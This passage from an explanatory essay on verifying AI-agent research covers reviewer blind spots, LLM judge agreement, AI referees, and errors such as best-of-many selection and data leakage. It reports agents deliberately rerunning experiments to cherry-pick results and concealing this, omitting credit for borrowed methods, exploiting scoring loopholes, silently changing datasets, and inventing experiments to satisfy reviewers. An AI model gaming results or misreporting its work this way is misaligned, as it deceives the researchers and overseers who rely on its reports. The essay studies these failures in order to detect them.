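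The two reviewers in the mixed pair also had blind spots in common. Separately, they found 56 and 64 errors, or 37.3% and 42.7%. If their misses were unrelated, together they should have found

r_A + r_B − r_A × r_B = 0.373 + 0.427 − 0.159 = 0.641

or about 96 of the 150. They found 85, and both missed the other 65.

The sizes of these gains are uncertain because the same model's three sets of reviews found 56, 37 and 29 errors, and the main comparison uses the best set. The records of the 360 same-model reviews also lack raw model output. For one set, 92% of the error descriptions appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files. Song couldn't confirm that those descriptions came from a review and excluded the set. The remaining same-model records are unverified, so the study's baseline can't be fully traced.

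A new reviewer can also introduce new mistakes. In at least 136 of 1,995 false alarms, the other companies' models appear to have flagged a real feature or tool as nonexistent, probably because it wasn't in their training data. Claude Code made the same mistake when it reported that GPT-5 was not a real model.

How carefully a model checks a draft may depend on what its prompt says about the agent that wrote it. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes a small test in which 30% of the drafts were faulty. When the prompt gave the true rate, the reviewing model looked something up in all 40 reviews. When the prompt put the rate at 3%, it looked nothing up in 29 of 40. Using the times set in the prompt, this saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but let through an extra 0.225 errors per draft. At the prompt's 600 minutes of later work per error, that added 135 minutes per draft. The test used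 only one reviewing model, but it is a reason not to tell a checker that the agent is reliable.

### A judge that agrees with itself

An LLM judge should be stable, giving the same verdict when it judges the same paper again, and valid, giving the right one. Stability is much easier to measure. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that the four judgements by GPT-6-Astra, the official judge in *Into the Unknown*, were unanimous on 90.0% of rubric items. The integrity verdict changed between repeats for only 11 of the 135 submissions. These results don't show that the verdicts were right, since a judge that never opened the logs could be just as stable.

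They then had Claude Opus 5.5 grade 30 of the submissions with the same instructions, rubric and grading code. The two judges' integrity verdicts compare as follows:

| | Second judge passes | Second judge fails |
|---|---|---|
| Official judge passes | 5 | 1 |
| Official judge fails | 7 | 17 |

The second judge passed 12 submissions and the official judge passed 6. Each judge was highly consistent across repeats, so random variation doesn't explain the gap. Nobody has reviewed the rubric items on which they disagreed, so it's unclear which judge was more accurate.

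On individual integrity items the judges agreed 81.2% of the time. That sounds high, but most items pass, so even random verdicts would often match. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Alfaqeeh and colleagues report a kappa of 0.38, which implies a chance agreement of about 70%. The judges therefore achieved a little over a third of the possible improvement on chance.

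Does a judge favour agents from its own company? The second judge, an Anthropic model, was more lenient with every group of agents, and the drop in failed items was largest for Anthropic's:

| Share of items failed | OpenAI's agents (8 submissions) | Anthropic's agents (13 submissions) | Open-weight agents (9 submissions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the official judge | 3.5% | 16.7% | 27.6% |
| By the second judge | 1.3% | 8.1% | 23.9% |
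| Drop in percentage points | 2.2 | 8.6 | 3.8 |

This doesn't establish favouritism, though with only 30 submissions the study can't rule it out. The differences between the groups are small enough to be chance (p = 0.26). The official judge had also failed so few items in the OpenAI agents' papers that their failures couldn't have dropped by 8.6 points. Proportionally, the second judge was most lenient with OpenAI's agents, cutting their failures by more than 60%, compared with about half for Anthropic's. The two judges also ran in different software with different access to files.

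A model can judge individual items consistently and still give inconsistent verdicts on whole submissions. *Into the Unknown* had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Astra each judge 52 submissions four times. Claude Opus 5.5's four runs agreed on 92.7% of integrity items, compared with 87.6% for GPT-6-Astra. But its runs agreed on the pass or fail verdict for only 69.2% of submissions, compared with 86.5% for GPT-6-Astra. One failed item is enough to fail a submission, so a changed item alters the verdict only if the submission passes every other item. GPT-6-Astra's changes seem to have fallen more often on submissions that were failing anyway.

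The team also compared the official judge with scientists, who each read three anonymous AI-written follow-ups to their own paper. The judge agreed with all 41 of the scientists' points about whether a paper had met its goal, 83% of the major weaknesses they named that the rubric covered, and 64% of their points about scientific quality and impact. This is some evidence of validity, but none of the three comparisons covered whether the numbers matched the logs, so they don't validate the integrity verdicts.

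Those verdicts also depend on a small part of each paper. Only two or three rubric items per submission deal with tracing numbers, while the papers Alfaqeeh and colleagues checked contained an average of 147 numbers. If 10% of a paper's numbers are wrong and the judge inspects three at random, it has a 27% chance (1 − 0.9³) of finding at least one wrong number. The chance is lower if the judge looks at headline results and the agent has been more careful with those, as Claude Opus 5.5 may have been.

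### AI reviewers

The Agents4Science conference used AI reviewers based on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 to write referee reports on whole papers. Chen and colleagues compared these reports with the findings of FabScore, which reads and runs the code. FabScore had found 1,027 fabricated claims in 38 papers, using a broad definition of "fabricated". The AI reviewers raised 142 of them (13.8%).

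| Type of fabrication | Found by FabScore | Also raised in a review |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 27 | 51.9% |
| Experiment | 883 | 10.2% |
| Result | 117 | 32.5% |

Of the 49 reviews that raised at least one of these claims, 31 (63.3%) pointed out a contradiction within the paper and only two (4.1%) pointed out a mismatch with the code. A reader can notice from the paper alone that its abstract and table disagree, but has to open the script to see that a success rate was typed into it.

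The 13.8% needs some care because it is a percentage of claims, and one bad evaluation script can spoil every number in a table. A few missed causes may therefore account for hundreds of missed claims. The comparison also covers only FabScore's findings, so it leaves out any problems that reviewers caught and FabScore missed. A language model decided whether each review had raised a claim.

A high score from an AI reviewer doesn't rule out hallucinated content either. Miyai and colleagues had DeepReviewer, a model trained to review papers, score 18 papers written by their Jr. AI Scientist system. Among the papers extending one earlier method, the researchers judged one that scored 6.00 to be the best. Others scored 6.25 and 6.50, but the researchers found more hallucinated numbers and claims in them. This sample is too small to show how often this happens, but it plausibly could happen because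 an agent can make invented results as complete and convincing as a reviewer could want.

Miyai and colleagues list "review-score hacking" among the risks of AI systems that write papers. Their own system revises each draft three times, partly in response to AI reviews. If a review asks for another experiment, the agent can describe one it never ran and still satisfy a reviewer who sees only the text. Agents4Science rejected earlier versions of their papers, and from its reviews they identified four weaknesses: small improvements, limited novelty, too few comparisons and thin theory. They themselves compared the manuscripts with the code and results to find false statements.

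AI reviewers can do more when they have the code and use it. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists spend 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms from reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the journals' human reviewers and from three AI agents that could open the supplementary files and any submitted code.

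| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Criticisms that were correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human for each paper | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated human for each paper | 79.1% | 36.2% |

The AI reviewers made more mistakes than the best human reviewers, but their correct criticisms were more often important. In 28 comments, the scientists who rated the reviews praised the AI reviewers for inspecting the code. In one case, GPT-5.2 compared the equations in a physics paper with the code and showed that readers couldn't tell which of two versions of the method the researchers had used. The scientist who rated this criticism was impressed, and admitted that they didn't regularly read code because "it would consume a substantial amount of time".

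In 37 comments, the AI reviewers said that something was missing from a paper when it was there, which is the most worrying weakness for a checker. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, criticised a study of air pollution for not correcting a known bias, although the paper gave an equation for the correction. Kim and colleagues think the agents lose track of details when they have to read many files. An agent's paper comes with code, logs and results, so a checker could easily make the same mistake and report a sound number as unsupported.

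Using several AI reviewers helps less than expected because their criticisms overlap. When Kim and colleagues paired criticisms of the same paper from two AI reviewers, about 21% of the pairs made the same point, compared with about 3% for two human reviewers. The three AI reviewers ran on models from three companies, so the overlap is consistent with the shared blind spots in Song's experiment.

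The study doesn't show how many fabrications such reviewers would find, because its papers were written by humans, later appeared in journals, and probably contained few invented experiments. The models also date from 2025.

### People

Most of the accuracy figures for checkers rest on human verdicts, and people also disagree with each other. Two scientists independently rated 908 of the criticisms in the *Nature* study. They agreed on whether a criticism was correct in 85.8% of cases, but on how significant it was in only 59.9%. Kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, was only 0.28 for correctness, because the scientists judged most criticisms correct and would often have agreed by chance. Another measure, designed for cases where most ratings fall in one category, gave 0.82. Reports of agreement scores should therefore name the measure and include the raw percentage.

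Tracing a number to a file is more clear-cut, and the two annotators in Alfaqeeh and colleagues' study ended up agreeing on 45 of 48 numbers.

Human checking is slow. The 469 hours covered 109 assessments of papers, or about 4.3 hours each. If tracing one number takes five minutes, a paper with 147 numbers would take about 12 hours, not including time to read the code for errors. People who use AI interactively also spend much of their time checking. *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (2026) cites a study in which 21 programmers spent 22.4% of their sessions thinking about and verifying an assistant's suggestions.

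What people check depends on their skills. *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* describes another study, in which 22 analysts examined AI-generated data analyses. Those comfortable with code read it, while others relied on plain-language explanations or went back to the original data. An explanation written by the agent has the same weakness as the completion checker that copied the launch list, because a mistaken agent may describe the intended analysis instead of the one it ran. The original data is a better source. In spatial biology, which studies where molecules and cells lie within tissue, this can mean looking at the tissue images.

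People are also swayed by an answer they have already seen. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports results on 122 questions that an AI model was unsure about, of which it got 46 right and 76 wrong. Seeing the model's leading answers made people much more accurate on the 46 but did not meaningfully help on the 76, where they adopted a wrong answer more than half the time. This imbalance didn't appear when people answered smaller parts of a question without seeing the model's answers.

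These were general questions, not research papers, but the same precaution is easy to take with a paper. To check the 0.045, a person can calculate the mean relative error over the three seeds from the result file and write it down before looking at the number in the paper or any checker's verdict. Alfaqeeh and colleagues took part of this precaution by hiding their checker's verdicts from the annotators.

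## Errors that pass every consistency check

Suppose the agent corrects the test sentence so that it credits the 0.061 to the older encoder in reference 12. The 0.045 traces to a result file, the code trains the encoder that the paper describes, and Figure 3 plots the right runs. The paper passes every check described so far, but the sentence can still mislead. For example, the agent may have repeated the experiment 20 times and reported only the best result, or tested the encoder on data that revealed the answers.

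### The best of many runs

If an agent repeats an experiment n times with different seeds and reports only the best score, the expected score is

E[best] = μ + σ × eₙ, where eₙ = n ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

Here μ is the average score and σ is the standard deviation between repeats. The formula assumes that the repeats are independent and follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). φ(x) is the height of the standard bell curve at x, and Φ(x) is the share of the area under that curve to the left of x. For x to be the best result, one repeat has to score x and the other n − 1 have to score lower, and any of the n repeats can be the best one.

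| Repeats | Expected lead of the best over the average, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 20 | 1.87 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

Lower error is better, so the lead is subtracted from the mean. Here σ is about 0.0023, the standard error of a three-seed mean in the earlier example. Suppose the encoder and a rival both have a true mean error of 0.049. The best of 20 three-seed experiments with the encoder will then have an expected error of 0.049 − 1.87 × 0.0023 = 0.0447. The paper reports 0.045, which makes the encoder appear 8% better than its equally accurate rival.

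Rerunning the code may not expose this error. With the published seeds, it should give roughly 0.045 again. With new seeds, five repeats might average 0.049 with a standard deviation of 0.0023. The tolerance rule in *ReproBridge* would then accept any value from about 0.042 to 0.056, which includes the reported number.

Agents do select results in this way. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarises InnovationEval, a test that the research group Epoch AI ran. Epoch AI asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a technique for improving a language model after its initial training. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. The researchers compared the results with the gain from Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique in a recent paper that neither model had seen.

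According to Alfaqeeh and colleagues, when the agents struggled to make progress, they reran near-identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset, so that random variation would make the method look better. The transcripts show that both models knew the reruns would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model). Its write-up mentioned them only in passing and for only some of the metrics, and Sol's didn't mention them.

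On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. The figure fell to 15% when the researchers counted only the part of the method that was within the rules and, because Sol's method was much slower, compared scores at similar training times. The drop combines both corrections, so it doesn't measure the effect of the selection alone. Fable 5's method had no real gain left.

Choosing the best run separately for each dataset inflates the reported score more than choosing one run overall. Suppose there are four datasets, and scores vary independently across runs with the same standard deviation σ on each. If an agent picks one of 20 runs by its average score, the inflation is 1.87 × σ / √4, or 0.93σ. If it picks the best run for each dataset and averages those scores, the inflation is 1.87σ, and no single trained model achieved the reported combination.

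An agent can also leave out the work it built on. Epoch AI later tested GPT-6 Astra, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. The model got the highest score in the test with a method derived from a partial reimplementation of SDPO. It had searched the starting code for that name, but it never mentioned SDPO or said that its method was based on existing work. The evidence of this omission was in the agent's transcript. Existence and support checks can't detect a missing reference because they examine only the references a paper contains.

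### Tests that are too easy

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and version 2 of The AI Scientist, for four methodological faults. The researchers invented a task that neither system's models could have memorised, in which a hidden rule accepts or rejects sequences of coloured shapes. The models date from 2025, so the error rates may not apply to current agents, but the tests show how such faults arise.

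The first test gave each system a list of 20 datasets of varying difficulty, under meaningless names, and asked it to choose four. The list was in a new random order each time, but Agent Laboratory picked the first four in 82.4% of the 945 runs in which it made a choice. The AI Scientist chose fairly evenly when it had no information about the datasets. When the list also gave the best previous score on each, the share of its choices from the easiest group rose from 18.0% to 47.1%. A paper based on those choices could report every score correctly and still overstate how well the method works.

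To find out whether the systems trained on the test data, Luo and colleagues flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels. With 30% flipped, even a model that had learned the rule perfectly could score only 70%, so a much higher score would suggest that the system had trained on the test data. They found no cases of this. One Agent Laboratory run scored 71%, but it had used only part of the data. On a random subset of 500 examples, for instance, chance alone would move the ceiling by about two percentage points. In another run, Agent Laboratory created its own dataset. The papers from these two runs did not disclose the changes. The AI Scientist also cut down or replaced the data in five runs, and its papers sometimes did not mention this.

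The metric test scored the same predictions in two equally reasonable ways, with label errors that lowered one score more than the other. Neither system consistently reported the higher score, but their choices depended on the order in which the task listed the metrics, and they sometimes substituted a metric of their own.

The most serious finding was that both systems favoured experiments with high test scores when choosing which one to write up, even when the other results were weak. Machine learning researchers normally choose between versions of a model using validation data and keep the test data for one final measurement. Luo and colleagues showed the problem by swapping the test scores of five finished experiments, so that the one with the best training and validation results had the worst test result, and then running each system's selection mechanism on them. Selecting on test scores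 builds the best-of-many problem into the software, so it can occur without the agent misreporting anything.

A language model that audited only the finished papers judged whether they had such faults with 51% accuracy, about as good as tossing a coin. When it also had the logs and code, its accuracy rose to 74% and its F1 score rose from 0.48 to 0.75.

Data leakage can also come from a single column in a table. *LeakBench* (2026) tests agents that build models to predict hospital patients' outcomes. A variable leaks if its value would not yet be known when a doctor needs the prediction. For example, a diagnosis that staff add to the record at discharge can't help anyone predict the outcome on admission. Such variables are often excellent predictors, so an agent that keeps whatever raises its validation score will tend to select them. In one of the tests, all the language-model setups selected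 leaking variables, whether or not the prompt stressed accuracy.

In data from several hospitals, one leaking model scored 0.28 on AUPRC, a measure that summarises precision and recall over all cut-offs. Without the leaking variables it scored 0.14, so half of its apparent performance came from leakage. The choice of metric can hide the problem. In another test with real data, leakage raised AUPRC by 0.38 but AUROC, the chance that the model ranks a patient with the outcome above one without it, by only 0.07.

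An ordinary test set won't reveal this kind of leak, because the test patients' records contain the same variable. The checker has to find out when each variable's value became available, which usually requires someone who knows how the hospital records its data. Refitting the model without the doubtful variables then shows how much of the score depended on them.

### The right number for the wrong reason

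*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* describes an agent whose results matched those of a published paper on classifying electrical pulses. The agent had no real pulses, so it generated some. Each class followed the formula

V(t) = A × (exp(−t/τ₂) − exp(−t/τ₁))

with its own range of values for the height A and the time constants τ₁ and τ₂, plus random noise. The agent then tried a series of improvements. The most effective was to replace each noisy pulse with a smooth curve fitted to it, which raised accuracy from 40% to 68.8%. The original paper reported exactly the same gain of 28.8 percentage points. The agent took the match as confirmation and concluded that the form of the input mattered most.

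But the agent had fitted the same formula it had used to create the data. The fit recovered A, τ₁ and τ₂, the values that distinguish the classes, so the classifier received something close to the label itself. The result is therefore weak evidence about real pulses, which may not follow the formula. Provenance checks would find nothing wrong with the 68.8%. Even the agreement with the original paper is suspicious, since a different dataset would be unlikely to give the same gain to a tenth of a point. Testing the method on measured pulses, or on pulses from a different formula, would show whether the explanation holds.

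In this case the agent's data couldn't test its explanation. In others the data contradict it. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite a 2026 position paper by Eulig, *Correct answer, wrong mechanism*, for the point that research agents may defend mechanisms that their own data contradict. A constructed example shows how this can happen without a false number. Suppose the agent writes that its encoder works "because it removes sensor noise", and the paper has this table:

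| Test data | Error of older encoder | Error of new encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy sensor readings | 0.061 | 0.045 |
| Simulated readings without noise | 0.052 | 0.036 |

The new encoder lowers the error by 0.016 in both rows. If it worked by removing noise, it should have little or no advantage on data without noise. Both rows may be traceable and reproducible, and the sentence that gives the explanation contains no number to trace. To catch the error, a reader has to work out what the explanation predicts and look for an experiment in which that prediction could fail. A reader could ask a language model to do the same for each causal explanation in a paper, though the weak results for interpretations in the Kosmos audit suggest that a person should review its answers.

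### Sound work that doesn't answer the question

An agent can also do competent work and report it accurately, yet achieve little. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions from two papers that human scientists had submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but not yet published. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. They completed all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions, and the scientists clearly rejected both resulting papers.

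Kirgis and colleagues list five recurring failures. The agents misjudged the standard for publishable research, responded unimaginatively to flaws in their designs, didn't abandon dead ends, managed their resources badly and drifted from their instructions. A second model, run in different software, failed in the same ways. Two papers are too few to estimate a failure rate, and the scientists already had their own answers in mind, which may have made them harder to satisfy.

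According to the trade publication R&D World, the agents' review tools raised many of the objections that the scientists later made, and one agent's own tool never recommended acceptance in ten rounds of revision. The agents mostly carried on despite these warnings. When the tools disagreed, the agents gave too much weight to the most lenient one and cited it in their final reports.

Original ideas were rare in a larger sample. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) examined 252 solutions to AI development tasks, taking the best of each model's three attempts at each task. A language model sorted them by type, and only three (1.2%) still counted as novel after people reviewed its choices. When agents departed from standard techniques, they more often exploited a loophole in the scoring than found a new method that worked. These tasks reward a higher score, so the results may be weak evidence about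 more open-ended science. Combining known techniques is also respectable work if the paper describes it as such. Owen and Bye add that progress has been exceptionally fast, so any of these results could soon be out of date.

### Plans, logs, hidden data and experts

A plan filed before the first run makes selection easier to see. For the encoder, it would name the datasets, the metric, the comparison method and the number of seeds, and say which result the paper will report. The plan needs a timestamp and has to be stored where the agent can't edit it.

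Prime Intellect does something similar in a contest in which agents try to train a language model in as few steps as possible. The agents start with a rulebook that sets out what they may change and what counts as a record. The mean result has to reach the target with statistical significance, so one lucky run isn't enough. Repeated attempts can still produce a false success. If each useless method has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 20 passes is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰).

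Writing a plan costs almost nothing, but following it can be expensive because it should specify enough runs to settle the question. A standard approximation for comparing two methods is

n ≈ 16 × σ² / d²

where d is the difference to be detected and n is the number of repeats of each method that gives an 80% chance of detecting it. To separate the agent's 0.045 from the 0.043 of reference 12's new encoder, with a standard deviation of 0.0023, takes about 21 three-seed experiments for each encoder, or 126 training runs in all. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) gives similar figures for coding agents. On its task, detecting the benefit of a newer model would take about 21 runs of each version, and telling two agents apart would take 39 to 113.

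A plan can also be wrong. An agent that discovers a flaw partway through should revise the plan, and the paper should then state which results came from the original plan and which from the revised one. It seems that no one has tested whether filing plans makes agents' papers more reliable.

A plan is of little use if the agent can hide the runs that went badly, so it needs an accompanying log of every run. The program that launches the jobs should write an entry as each one starts, before anyone knows the result. A reader can then count the attempts behind a reported number and use the table above to estimate how much luck could have added to it. Total GPU use provides a rough cross-check. If the runs in a paper account for 900 GPU-hours and the agent used 3,000, somebody should ask what the other 2,100 were used for.

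Such a list takes little storage, but someone or something has to read it. Asking the agent to keep it honestly is probably not enough. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Akata, 2026) reports on more than 18,000 agent runs on four scientific tasks. Telling an agent to verify its answer barely changed how it verified its work, but giving it a dedicated verification tool changed this substantially. About 54% of the variation in outcomes was between repeated runs of the same setup, which leaves a lot of room for picking a good run.

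Researchers could also state how they chose which results to report. Ding and colleagues looked for such statements in their survey of research agents, but their two coders agreed less often on this point than on whether the code was public. A vague statement such as "we report representative results" doesn't explain that choice. The number of runs and the rule for choosing among them would fit in one sentence.

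Testing on data that the agent never sees is a more direct way to check whether a result is luck. In a benchmark from the company Bespoke Labs, agents can submit as many solutions as they like in 24 hours. They see a validation score each time but never the score on the hidden test data, so they can't tune to the test data directly. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, the agents' gains over the starting code shrank by two thirds on data from a later year than the one they had tuned on. Some of that drop may be due to a change between the years rather than overfitting.

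Setting aside hidden data leaves less for training, and a small medical study may not have enough data to do it. Someone other than the agent also has to store the hidden data and run the final test. Repeated use makes that test less reliable, because reporting the best of 20 submissions on the same hidden set brings back the selection problem. The test also won't catch a leaking variable if the hidden records contain it too.

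Catching wrong explanations and unimportant questions mostly requires an expert reader. This is the slowest remedy, since each paper can take a specialist hours. Experts also need more than the PDF. In InnovationEval, the researchers learned that the reruns were deliberate by reading the transcripts, and Sol's write-up would have given a reader no reason to look.
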